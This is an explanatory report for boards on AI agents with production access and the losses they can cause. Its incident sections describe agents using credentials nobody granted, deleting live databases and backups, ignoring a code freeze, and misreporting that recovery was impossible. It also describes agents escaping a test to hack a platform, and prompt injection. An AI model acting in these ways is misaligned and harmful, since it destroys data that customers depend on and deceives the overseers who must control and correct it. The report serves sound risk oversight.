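# Board oversight of AI systems with production access: financial exposure, legal liability and the questions to ask

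## AI systems with production access and what a board decides about them

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, without a person choosing each step. While a chatbot only drafts a reply to a customer, an agent can look up the customer's account, write the reply, send it and issue the refund. Companies increasingly let agents do such work in production, meaning on the live systems and data that customers and the business depend on. In early 2025 most people used AI through chat windows without tools, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), a submission to the US standards institute by a body that maintains login standards. A year later agents were routinely running code, sending email and making payments inside companies.

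Savings are part of the reason companies are in a hurry. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology regulator, describes how Dayos, a software firm, replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent in 45 days and cut its licence costs by $121,000 a year. The agent closes about 60% of tickets without an engineer. Dayos has a commercial interest in promoting these figures because it sells the platform the agent runs on.

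IMDA also acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent. For a director, the label matters less than whether the program itself can send a change to a live system.

### From an instruction to a change in a live system

Suppose a finance clerk tells an AI system to refund the customers whom the company charged twice yesterday. The model receives the instruction and a list of available tools, each with a short description. It responds with a request to run one of them, such as a search of yesterday's payments. Ordinary software outside the model runs the search and returns the result, and the model then picks the next tool. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from the US institute NIST (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), depicts this process as a loop that an agent may repeat many times, collecting more data on each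 pass.

Eventually the model picks the refund tool, which sends the payment system a request with a credential (a password, key or token that proves its holder may act). The payment system checks whether the credential is valid and covers refunds, and if so, it issues the refund.

That check does not test whether the refund is correct. If the model has picked forty customers whom the company charged only once, the payment system still pays them. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) wrote that before a service acts, it should establish that the agent is the software it appears to be and that a particular person delegated this particular authority to it. But the Model Context Protocol, the leading standard for connecting models to tools, initially had no authentication. Even after its developers added some, South found no settled standard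 for how the connecting software should log in to the final system, and companies often wrote their own code for that step.

A credential limits losses more firmly than an instruction does. If an agent is only told never to refund more than $500, a larger refund is unlikely but still possible. The agent cannot issue a larger single refund if the payment system rejects any refund above $500 made with its credential, provided it cannot obtain another. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, states more generally that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce.

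Most of the worry is about privileged access, which is permission to do what ordinary users cannot, such as deleting databases, changing settings, granting permissions or releasing payments. The harm from a mistake with such access depends largely on its reach, meaning how many systems, records, customers or dollars one action can affect (engineers call this "blast radius"). It also depends on whether anyone can undo the action. An action is irreversible if the company cannot undo it within the time the business can tolerate, which is as much a commercial test as a technical one. For example, a four-day database outage may be disastrous for an airline even if engineers can restore all the data. Some actions are hard to undo because outsiders have already relied on them, such as a contract or an email to an external party, both examples from IMDA.

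IMDA separates what an agent is able to do, its "action-space", from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides how to go about a task. An agent with little autonomy proposes actions and a person approves each one. One with more autonomy stops for approval only at critical steps, and one with the most works alone while people check the record afterwards. Directors should distinguish action-space from autonomy when they listen to management. An agent that can only read files cannot delete anything even if it works unsupervised, though it may leak what it reads. An assurance that "a person is in the loop" describes only the agent's autonomy, not what it could do if that person approved the wrong request.

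### Three ways an agent gets its access

**The agent uses an employee's permissions.** An employee gives the agent a password or token, or runs it on a laptop where the employee is already logged in. The OpenID Foundation called this credential sharing the most pressing security threat to agent systems, ahead of any novel technical attack. Its members described private equity firms whose AI assistants examine merger targets by logging in to email and document stores as a partner, and insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters.

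When an agent borrows an employee's access, any estimate of the maximum loss must include everything the employee could do, which is usually far more than the task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts in which the holders used only 1% of their permissions. People mostly leave the other 99% unused because they stick to their jobs, but an agent looking for a way to finish a task may try any of it. The logs also show the employee's name against every action, so an investigator may be unable to establish whether the person or the agent did the damage.

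A cleaner form of this arrangement is what South calls true delegation. The agent acts on behalf of a named person but has its own identity and only part of that person's authority, and both names appear in the record. A director who hears that an agent "acts as the user" should find out which form management means.

**It holds a service account.** A service account belongs to a program and has its own credential. Companies had many of these long before agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites surveys by CyberArk, a security vendor, that found several dozen machine identities for every human one. According to the same work, a developer usually creates a long-lived credential, stores it in a configuration file and grants it standing permissions, and nobody reviews it again. OpenID Foundation members had seen agents using tokens that lasted four months, although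 the foundation recommends lifetimes of minutes for most operations.

The loss can extend to everything the agent's account can access, and that access grows unnoticed. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that a single agent may hold credentials for customer records, email, cloud infrastructure and payments at the same time. If a whole department shares an agent, everyone in it can use the agent to get things their own accounts don't allow, and so can an outsider who takes over any one of those accounts. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) examines this case for an agent that helps developers with company source code.

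Financial exposure is easiest to estimate when a service account serves a single agent, because someone can list and reduce the account's permissions. Microsoft, however, advises against using ordinary service accounts for agents because nothing forces a company to name a person responsible for the account, and the logs don't identify its actions as an agent's. Microsoft sells the alternative it recommends, but its objection about the lack of a named person is fair.

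**The agent finds an exposed credential.** Developers leave keys in old scripts, settings files and shared folders, and an agent that can search those files can use what it finds. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reported that in April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental firms, used a powerful token from an unrelated file to delete the live customer database in nine seconds.

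Credentials that an agent finds on its own are the hardest to limit, because they aren't on any list of the access the company granted. Management can truthfully report that it gave an agent access only to a test system and still be wrong about what the agent can destroy. The better question is what the agent can read from where it runs, and whether any of that would give it access to a live system. Agents on employees' own machines need particular attention because they have access to local files and to browser sessions that are already open.

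### How an agent differs from an employee and from a script

The controls companies already have for staff and for conventional automation don't fit agents well, though management will often propose extending one set or the other to them.

| | Employee | Fixed script | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow enough for colleagues to notice a mistake midway | Very fast | Slower than a script, far faster than a person |
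| Predictability | Varies, within the limits of training and habit | Same input, same action | May act differently on identical instructions |
| Accountability | Can explain the decision, and faces discipline or a lawsuit | Has an author and a change history | Has neither duties nor assets; people around it must answer |

Like an AI agent, a bad script can wreck a database in seconds, but engineers can test a script on the exact steps it will later perform. An agent works out its steps as it goes, and *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), a SiliconANGLE commentary by two industry analysts, estimates that it may carry out thousands of them before a person knows about it. A company can make the agent wait for approval, but IMDA warns that people who approve requests all day start to trust the system and stop reading, so approval works best when the company saves it for a few serious actions.

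The Australian Signals Directorate attributes this unpredictability to random variation in the model's output, differences in the background material the model is given, and changes in its environment. An agent may also reach its goal in a way that nobody wanted. The Directorate (August 2026) described an assistant that a gym member had asked to book classes. It changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved that, and the agent could not reverse it. Little was at stake in this case, but the same behaviour would be more serious in an agent with access to a payment system.

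The standard security rule of least privilege, which is to grant only the access a task requires, is hard to apply here because nobody can list that access precisely without knowing the steps in advance. Booth and colleagues put this to the public as an open question in February 2026. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counted more than 600 formal responses to their paper, and in November NIST was still presenting its next steps. A board that asks whether the company's agents meet "the standard" for access should expect to hear that there is no settled standard.

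Accountability is harder to establish when several agents share a job. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a payment that goes wrong after one agent plans it, another gathers the data and a third executes it. Because each agent works within a limited scope and the logs are stored in different places, it is difficult to tell which component or design choice caused the error.

Agents are not worse than people at every job. Employees delete databases too, and an agent with its own identity and a complete log may well leave a better record than a tired engineer working late at night. But many companies have given agents access without giving them their own identity or keeping a complete log.

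### Who decides what

A company that develops AI models has to consider what its model might do in anyone's hands. Most companies only deploy agents, so their problem is narrower. They generally cannot retrain the model, but they choose the agent's tools, credentials and approval steps, and how it can be stopped. IMDA places several other businesses between the developer and the deployer, including platform providers, builders of agent software and suppliers of tools. One company can fill more than one role. For example, a bank that builds its own agent on a rented model is both builder and deployer. IMDA holds that the deployer stays accountable for the agent's actions regardless of who supplied the parts, but this is guidance, and contracts and courts may divide the cost differently.

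A deployer's board first has to decide whether to allow production access at all. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, that rules out an agent that issues refunds or releases code. IMDA is more permissive. It advises organisations to limit the agent, assess the remaining risk, and accept that risk if it is tolerable. This approach is more realistic for a company whose agents are already in use. But a board that follows it departs from the published advice of six government agencies and should record why, especially because directors owe legal duties of oversight.

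If the answer is yes, the board sets the limits. Its risk appetite is the amount and kind of loss it has said it will accept, and for agents this needs to be concrete enough that an engineer could tell when a proposal breaches it. Dayos, for example, sorted its IT tickets by how bad an error would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent resets passwords by itself, needs an engineer's approval to repair a faulty connection between systems, and does not touch production releases, security changes or permissions. A board should ask management for a similar table rather than draw one up itself, decide which work is off limits to the agent, and then test management's answers against evidence such as a timed restore.

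IMDA's division of responsibilities groups board members and senior executives together as "key decision makers". That is too coarse for board oversight, because the executives who want an agent's savings would also set its limits. A more useful division has the risk committee examine the exposure. The committee looks at the expected annual loss, which is how often a kind of loss happens in a year multiplied by its average cost. It looks separately at the tail loss, a rare loss large enough to threaten the company's plans, capital or survival, because this risk can be unacceptable even when the expected annual loss is acceptable.

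The general counsel covers liability and records: what the company has promised customers, what its vendors have promised in return, and whether the logs would show who or what acted. Management grants and removes access, monitors the agents, stops them and restores what they break. SiliconANGLE's analysts want companies to settle in advance what each party may do, who can halt the agent, who holds proof of its actions and who bears the cost. Management has to answer for the permissions and the halting. Counsel has to be satisfied about the proof and the cost before an incident, because the company can't recreate logs it never kept.

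All of them need an agent register, which lists the company's AI agents and records each one's owner, access, reach and stopping method. Microsoft distinguishes an agent's owner, who administers it technically, from its sponsor, who is accountable for it to the business and decides whether to keep it. If the register names only an engineer, nobody is assigned the sponsor's role.

It will also be incomplete at first. *Rebuilding AI Governance to Oversee Agents* (Bernhardt, 2026), an article for the US directors' association NACD, argued that most companies wrote their AI rules for a tool that waits for a request and stops when it has finished. It also argued that agents set up by employees without permission are now a blind spot for boards. Those agents typically run on the employee's own login, so the company's logs record their actions as the employee's.

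## How AI systems with production access have caused losses

An agent with production access can cause a loss in three ways. It can make a mistake, it can act on false or hostile material it reads, or an outsider can steal and use its credentials. A company needs different controls against each, and the cause may affect whether a vendor or an insurer pays. The case with the fullest public record is a mistake, the deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026.

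### PocketOS

On Friday 24 April, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car-rental firms use to run their bookings, payments and vehicle records. The company's founder described the incident a day later (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent, the popular coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test copy of the system when it hit a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for another credential, found a token in a file unrelated to the job, and used it to send one command to Railway, the firm that hosts PocketOS's data. The command took nine seconds to delete the storage volume that held the database, along with the volume's backups, which Railway kept in the same place.

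Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirmed that the token carried the widest access Railway offers. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab disagreed and listed narrower kinds, including one tied to a single project, but conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

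A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the loss, and a delay would have made it easy to reverse. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. But the agent used the API, the channel through which programs send commands, where Railway carried out deletions immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour window to the API. PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, but they did not stop it from deleting the volume.

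The first to be affected were PocketOS's customers, the rental firms. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Customers who had signed up in those three months were missing from the restored database, but the payment processor was still billing them. Crane expected this mismatch to take weeks to fix, and had contacted lawyers. Crane gave no dollar figure for the losses.

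Sources differ on how much data was recovered. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in its incident monitor, lists "significant data loss". *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study by the data-security vendor Cyera written a month after the event, says some recent data was permanently lost. But Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all its data back, Railway told Live Science the same for *'I violated every principle I was given'*, and Crane later confirmed the recovery. I would trust the people involved, because an AI system wrote the OECD summary and the Cyera study relied on press coverage.

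The length of the outage is also uncertain. The usual figure is 30 hours, which seems to come from Crane's remark that, 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. By then, customers were working from the old backup. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that Railway needed two days to recover the rest of the data.

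PocketOS was also lucky that its agent deleted a whole volume, because Railway keeps safeguards against that kind of loss. Another Railway customer, who had accidentally erased data inside a database, later asked for the same recovery on the company's support forum, in the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, and was told that the two cases are very different. A smaller mistake by PocketOS's agent might have been harder to reverse.

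Much of the coverage focused on the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. Crane treated this as evidence. Live Science was more careful, noting that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the conversation so far, and may produce what the user seems to want. An investigator should rely on the hosting provider's logs instead.

### Replit and Amazon Web Services

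A case from July 2025 gives a practical reason to distrust an agent's account of its own actions. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent made by Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reported that the agent nevertheless deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version would not work, but he tried anyway and got the data back.

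The freeze failed because nothing enforced it. The agent was doing development work but could still write to the production database, which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said should never have been possible. Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases, improving its recovery tools and building a planning-only mode for the agent. The lasting damage seems to have been small, but it could have been much larger if Lemkin had believed the agent and told people their data was gone.

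The facts of one incident at Amazon are disputed. In mid-December 2025, a tool that customers of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), use to track their cloud spending was interrupted for 13 hours. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* noted that the newspaper's information came from four unnamed people.

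Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon's AWS*, which relayed the same reporting, said Amazon normally wants several people to approve a significant change. The deletion went ahead without those approvals because Kiro had inherited the permissions of the engineer in charge of it, and a configuration mistake had made those permissions wider than Amazon intended.

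Amazon blamed user error, specifically the misconfigured access, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person acting by hand. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, it called the involvement of AI a "coincidence". It also rejected the Financial Times' claim that a second event had affected AWS.

The two accounts of the December event differ less than they seem to. Amazon's reply did not deny that Kiro carried out the deletion, and the press account includes the permissions mistake. Amazon is correct that access control failed, because with the right permissions a second person would have seen the plan and could have stopped it. "Coincidence" is too strong, though, because Kiro selected the deletion that the wide permissions allowed, when a less drastic repair may have been available. Amazon markets Kiro and has an obvious interest in attributing the event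 to access control. It responded by making peer review compulsory for production access, which would guard against mistakes by both people and AI agents.

The incident cost almost nothing to anyone outside Amazon. The company said it affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. The AWS incident lasted thirteen hours but did far less harm than the nine-second incident at PocketOS, so an incident's length is a poor guide to its cost.

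### Amazon's retail outages and the 6.3 million lost orders

Amazon's shopping site then had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, which cites the Financial Times. Later coverage often treats two of them as one.

On 2 March, Amazon customers saw wrong delivery times when they added items to their carts. Business Insider's *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool* reported that this led to nearly 120,000 lost orders and about 1.6 million website errors, and that an internal review named Amazon's AI tool Q as one of the primary contributors.

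On 5 March, Amazon customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. A summary of Business Insider's reporting, *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, links the widely repeated figure of 6.3 million lost orders to this second outage, along with a 99% fall in North American orders. Amazon attributed the outage to a software code deployment, Rooprai reported for Reuters that day. Openclawai-io.pages.dev, a weak source that also relays Business Insider, adds that the deployment bypassed Amazon's safety checks. None of these accounts ties AI to the 5 March outage in particular. Citing 6.3 million orders as lost to AI therefore overstates the documented figure of 120,000 about fifty times. The 120,000 figure counts orders, not dollars, and some of those shoppers presumably came back later.

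It is less clear how far AI was to blame that spring. The Financial Times saw a briefing note for an engineering meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" whose common features included a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". Roytburg, again citing the newspaper, wrote that the reference to AI was gone from the note by the time of the meeting. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. It said that in that incident an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

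Amazon did not date that incident, but it is presumably the one of 2 March. Amazon's denial and the briefing note could both be accurate, because they cover different periods. The note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon was answering for a few outages in a single week. Amazon also stated, in Rogelberg (2026), *'Proceed with caution'*, that junior engineers do not need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. NDTV, drawing on Business Insider, reported that Amazon had meanwhile begun a 90-day "code safety reset" on 335 critical systems, with two reviews for each change. That requirement covers all changes to those systems, so Amazon could introduce it and still deny having an approval rule specific to AI.

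### Misled agents and stolen access

The outdated wiki is a mild example of the second cause, an agent misled by what it reads. Nobody attacked Amazon's tool, but it treated an old page as current, and an engineer acted on the result. The mistake reached production through the engineer's access, so a register that lists only agents able to change production could miss a tool like this one.

An attacker can exploit the same weakness by planting instructions in an email, a web page or a support ticket that the agent will read. Security specialists call this prompt injection. If the agent follows them, the payment system or database accepts the resulting request because the agent's credential is valid.

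The third cause, stolen access, doesn't require the agent to do anything wrong. In April 2026, Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, disclosed a breach. An employee had connected an AI tool from another company, Context.ai, to Vercel's systems. According to Kiteworks' *AI Agents*, attackers compromised that tool and used the access the employee had granted to get inside. Kiteworks sells data-security products and uses the story to promote them, but it is right that whoever takes over an agent can do whatever the agent could. The missing safeguard was a limit on the access one employee could grant to an outside tool, and better model behaviour would not have helped.

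In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents running two of its models had left a closed internal test, reached the open internet without human direction and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) recounts the disclosure. One of the models was a research prototype, and few companies run tests of this kind. The case matters to most boards because Hugging Face was hacked by agents it had not deployed. Reducing the permissions of a company's own agents does not protect it from outside agents, so this risk belongs with the company's ordinary defences against attack.

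### How often it happens

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often agents cause losses. The largest count comes from Halamish and Tokarev, who gathered 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 from incident databases, the security press and online forums. They sorted the reports with an AI model and reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, of which 188 involved no outside attacker.

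Their breakdown by type is more useful than the totals:

| Type of incident | Cases |
|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 |
| Weak access controls, bypassed safeguards or excess privileges | 59 |
| Service or physical disruption | 30 |
| Silent corruption, such as invented records or faked test results | 23 |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 |
| Money lost or wasted | 19 |

Silent corruption deserves more of a board's attention than its 23 cases alone would justify. Engineers notice a deleted database within minutes and know to look for the backup. If an agent has been writing invented records for two months, the backups contain them too, and the company may already have used them to bill customers or report results.

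The numbers are rough, however. The categories add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344, and Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. Some cases, such as robotaxis that stranded their passengers and an agent that erased most of a user's Windows computer, have little to do with corporate production systems. Three of the financial cases each involve a $47,000 bill run up by an agent stuck in a loop, and I suspect at least two describe the same incident. The study also supports Cyera's sales pitch for a product for controlling agents, which it launched that summer.

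The count also misses some incidents. Halamish and Tokarev believe, probably rightly, that companies seldom disclose leaked secrets or excessive permissions, especially when they have fixed the problem quietly. They found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. More agents would produce more incidents even if each agent had become safer, and people are more willing to post about their own incidents after a few famous cases.

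Any count drawn from public reports will also include mistakes by the press. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that a production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its servers and that the agent had deleted an edited season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*, repeated the claim that this happened five weeks before the premiere and that there was no backup. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved, according to Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. The raw footage survived, but editors had to cut the series again and TV4 moved it to 2027. TV4's finding is the better evidence, so the case should not count as an AI incident unless new evidence emerges.

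Surveys avoid the problem of unreported cases by asking companies directly. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (The News International, September 2026) reported on a Harris Poll survey for Dataiku, which sells AI software. In the survey, 53% of British chief information officers said they had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers, compared with 31% across all eight countries surveyed. In Britain, 68% said they would need more than a day to detect a misbehaving agent, and only 49% could produce a record of what an agent had done.

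The poll covered 685 officers, so the British group was probably small. An earlier Dataiku poll of 600 had 75 British respondents, according to IT Brief UK. With a group of that size, chance could move the 53% by about eleven points either way. That is not enough to explain the gap with the other countries, but British officers may notice or admit more breaches. "Went rogue" is the headline's phrase, while the question was about breaches of policy, which can range from a deleted database to a badly worded email.

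Other surveys have produced figures ranging from 47% to 88%, depending heavily on what each counted as an incident and whom it asked. Kelly (2026) reported ServiceNow's figure a month later in *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident" in the last year*. DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) covered a survey by Gravitee, and Mascellino's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026) covered one by the research firm EMA. A Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the security vendor Zenity, found that 47% of respondents had had an agent security incident within a year.

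The public evidence does not give a board the incident rate it needs to estimate an expected annual loss, because neither Cyera's count nor the surveys include the number of agents in use or the number of actions they took. The surveys also count a firm with one agent and one minor incident the same as a firm with a thousand agents and a disaster. The evidence does show what kinds of loss are possible. A company's own log of agent errors and near misses is a better start for estimating how often losses occur, even if it covers only a few months.

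### Whether these are ordinary access failures

Many engineers would say that AI is incidental to these losses. Companies have always granted excessive permissions, left keys in files and kept backups in the wrong place, and people have always broken things as a result. Amazon made this argument about AWS. According to Computing, some of Crane's critics argued similarly, putting much of the blame on PocketOS's own choices.

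In November 2026, Microsoft 365 went down, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped every departure in the United States for four hours, and Workday, Chase and United also had failures. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, pointed out that by the organisations' own accounts none of these was an attack. The causes were a months-old fix, a router installation, a disaster-recovery test and a software bug. Nobody has shown that an agent was responsible for any of them, yet the disruption was far wider than at PocketOS or Replit. Goldstein also cites a KPMG survey in which 40% of US technology leaders reported weekly disruptions from weaknesses in their basic IT systems. With IT failures this common, it is not very surprising that half of companies can recall an incident with an agent.

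The objection can be tested on each case by asking what would have prevented the loss and what the agent added to it.

| Case | What would have prevented or contained it | What the agent added |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A token limited to web domains, or a delay before deletion | Looked for a credential nobody had given it, then deleted data to fix a login problem |
| Replit | Separate test and live databases | Made changes during a freeze, then gave wrong information about recovery |
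| AWS, December 2025 | Approval by a second person | Chose to delete the environment |
| Amazon retail, probably 2 March | An up-to-date wiki, or a check of the advice against another source | Presented old information as current |
| Vercel | A limit on what staff may connect to outside tools | Nothing; the attackers used its access |

Security teams knew about every control in the middle column long before agents existed, so the objection is right about the remedy. A company that fixes its permissions and backups will also be better protected against mistakes by tired engineers and bad router installations. A vendor that offers a special AI product as the main answer to these cases should have to explain why the ordinary controls aren't enough.

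It explains less well why the losses happened. An engineer with a login problem in a test system might have found Crane's token, but would probably not have used it to delete a storage volume without asking anyone. At Replit, a person who knew about the freeze would have had to ignore it on purpose. Crane's token could already delete data, but this did no harm until an agent looked for a way around an obstacle. So a board can't assume that permissions are safe because they have caused no problems so far, and it should not accept past losses from human error as an estimate of future losses from agents with the same access.

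## Listing the systems and estimating the exposure in money

There is no reliable public incident rate, so a company has to estimate its own exposure. Management starts with the agent register and ranks the agents by how much damage each could do. For the few at the top, it writes down how a loss would happen, then estimates how often that might occur and what it would cost. The board has to test these estimates, so directors need to know how management arrives at them.

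### Building the register

Starting with the production systems is a better way to list agents than asking department heads, which will miss the ones that employees set up on their own. Every database, cloud account and payment system accepts a limited set of credentials, and engineers can find out which person or program uses each. Management will find more agents in AI vendors' invoices and employees' expense claims.

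The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to periodically compare the register with the agents that are running, and to deny access to any agent or key that isn't on it. Denying access is more effective, because the owner of an unlisted agent will come forward when it stops working. But it may interrupt something the business needs, so engineers should give a warning and cut off one system at a time. Agents that use an employee's login will still go undetected.

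A register also goes out of date quickly, so updating it once a year is not enough. Halamish and Tokarev describe a case in which, according to the user, a coding agent created a new cloud project, with its own billing setup, without explicit authorisation. Agents can also start other agents, and the people in charge may not notice.

Owner, access, reach and stopping method are enough to control an agent, but estimating losses takes a few more facts:

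- which credentials the agent could find from where it runs
- roughly how many actions it takes in a week
- which AI model and which cloud provider it depends on
- when someone last timed how long it takes to undo its work.

An error count means little without the number of actions the system took. Two errors in fifty refunds is alarming, but two in fifty thousand may be better than the staff managed. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems by their consequences, therefore requires every rate to come with its denominator.

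### Ranking the agents

Four properties largely determine how bad an agent's mistake can get: its reach, whether the company can reverse the action, how fast the agent works, and how long it takes someone to notice. Multiplying the agent's speed by the detection time gives the number of actions it can take before anyone notices. Suppose a refund agent can issue 40 refunds an hour, each of up to $500. If it goes wrong on a Friday evening and nobody notices for 60 hours, it could pay out $1.2 million. A cap of $2,000 an hour in the payment system would limit the payout to $120,000.

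The table ranks five agents that an online retailer might run.

| Rank | Agent | Reach | Can the company undo it? | Speed | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Database maintenance | The order database and its backups | Not if the backups go too | Seconds | Minutes |
| 2 | Stock records | Stock counts for every product | Partly, because newer backups contain the same errors | Hundreds of records a day | Weeks |
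| 3 | Pricing | Every price on the site | Prices yes, completed sales often not | Minutes | Hours |
| 4 | Refunds | One customer at a time, up to $500 | Rarely, once the money has left | 40 an hour | Up to a weekend |
| 5 | Sales reports | Reads sales totals, changes nothing | Nothing to undo, but a leak is permanent | Minutes | Days |

The stock agent ranks above the pricing agent, even though it is slow and each of its errors is small, because the retailer may order goods based on wrong counts for weeks before anyone finds out. A ranking by speed alone would have put it near the bottom.

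A simple rule is to put any agent that can take an irreversible action across the whole company at the top of the list, however well it does on other properties. Management may instead suggest scoring each property from one to five and adding up the scores, but this can place an agent that is moderately bad in every respect above one that could destroy the only copy of the order database.

The Australian Signals Directorate also advises organisations to classify an agent's actions by likelihood. That belongs at a later step, because likelihood is the number people know least about. If they guess early on that something is "very unlikely", they may drop the most dangerous agent from the list before anyone has examined it.

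### Writing the loss scenarios

Each scenario should specify the agent, its action, the system affected and how the company recovers, because "the AI agent malfunctions" is too vague to put a price on. In one possible scenario for the retailer, the top-ranked agent, which does maintenance, deletes the live order database while fixing a fault, and engineers restore it from backup in 30 hours. In another, the agent deletes the backups as well. Management should estimate the two separately rather than average them, because they differ greatly in cost and a different control prevents each.

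The retailer has sales of $730 million a year, or $2 million a day, and all of it passes through the order database. The exposure is the loss that a failure of the database would cause, not the $730 million that passes through it. *R-BED* makes the same distinction. The retailer's margin, meaning what it keeps after the cost of the goods and other costs that rise and fall with sales, is 30%, so an hour without sales costs it $25,000.

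For the ordinary deletion, with the backups intact, the loss breaks down as follows.

| Part of the loss | How to estimate it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lost margin | 30 hours at $25,000 | $0.75 million |
| Recovery | Overtime, outside specialists, rebuilding recent orders | $0.4 million |
| Customer credits | Refunds and vouchers for late or lost orders | $0.6 million |
| Claims | Customers or business partners who demand compensation | None assumed |
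| Penalties | Fines from regulators | None assumed |
| Total | | $1.75 million |

Each line could be wrong. Some shoppers will order the next day instead, so $0.75 million in lost margin may be too high. If the deletion happened in the busiest week of the year, when sales might be four times the average, the lost margin would be $3 million. The two lines with no cost are right only if no personal data leaked and no partner had a contract promising uninterrupted service, and the general counsel should confirm both.

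The retailer assumes a deletion that also destroys the backups would cost $25 million. Two weeks without sales would account for $8.4 million of that in lost margin. The company would also have to rebuild its records from payment data and emails, compensate customers whose orders it could no longer find, and deal with claims and perhaps regulators. Management should break down the $25 million like the smaller figure. It is the most important number in the estimate and the most likely to be a guess, because nobody at the company has experienced such an event.

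These are losses before any payment from an insurer or a vendor. Insurance policies may exclude the event and vendor contracts usually cap what the vendor pays, so subtracting recoveries at this stage would hide the loss the company must be able to survive.

A board deciding whether to use the agent at all should also compare it with the people who would otherwise do the work. *R-BED* defines the incremental loss as the loss with the AI system minus the loss without it, and notes that the result can be negative. If the retailer's engineers used to cause one such deletion every ten years, only the loss from deletions above that rate is incremental. To decide how much to spend on backups, though, the board needs the total loss, since the backups have to work whoever deletes the database.

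### FAIR and simulation

FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) is the best-known method for combining the frequency and cost of losses. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) describes it as one of the most established ways to quantify cyber risk. General standards such as ISO/IEC 27005 don't prescribe a single method for estimating the frequency or cost of losses.

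The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". An analyst can split the frequency into how often something acts in a way that could cause a loss, and the chance that the loss then occurs. The retailer might expect its agent to attempt one wrongful deletion a year and its controls to stop four out of five such attempts. That gives 0.2 wrongful deletions a year, or one every five years. This split shows where each control helps. Clearer instructions might reduce the number of attempts, while tighter permissions reduce the share that succeed.

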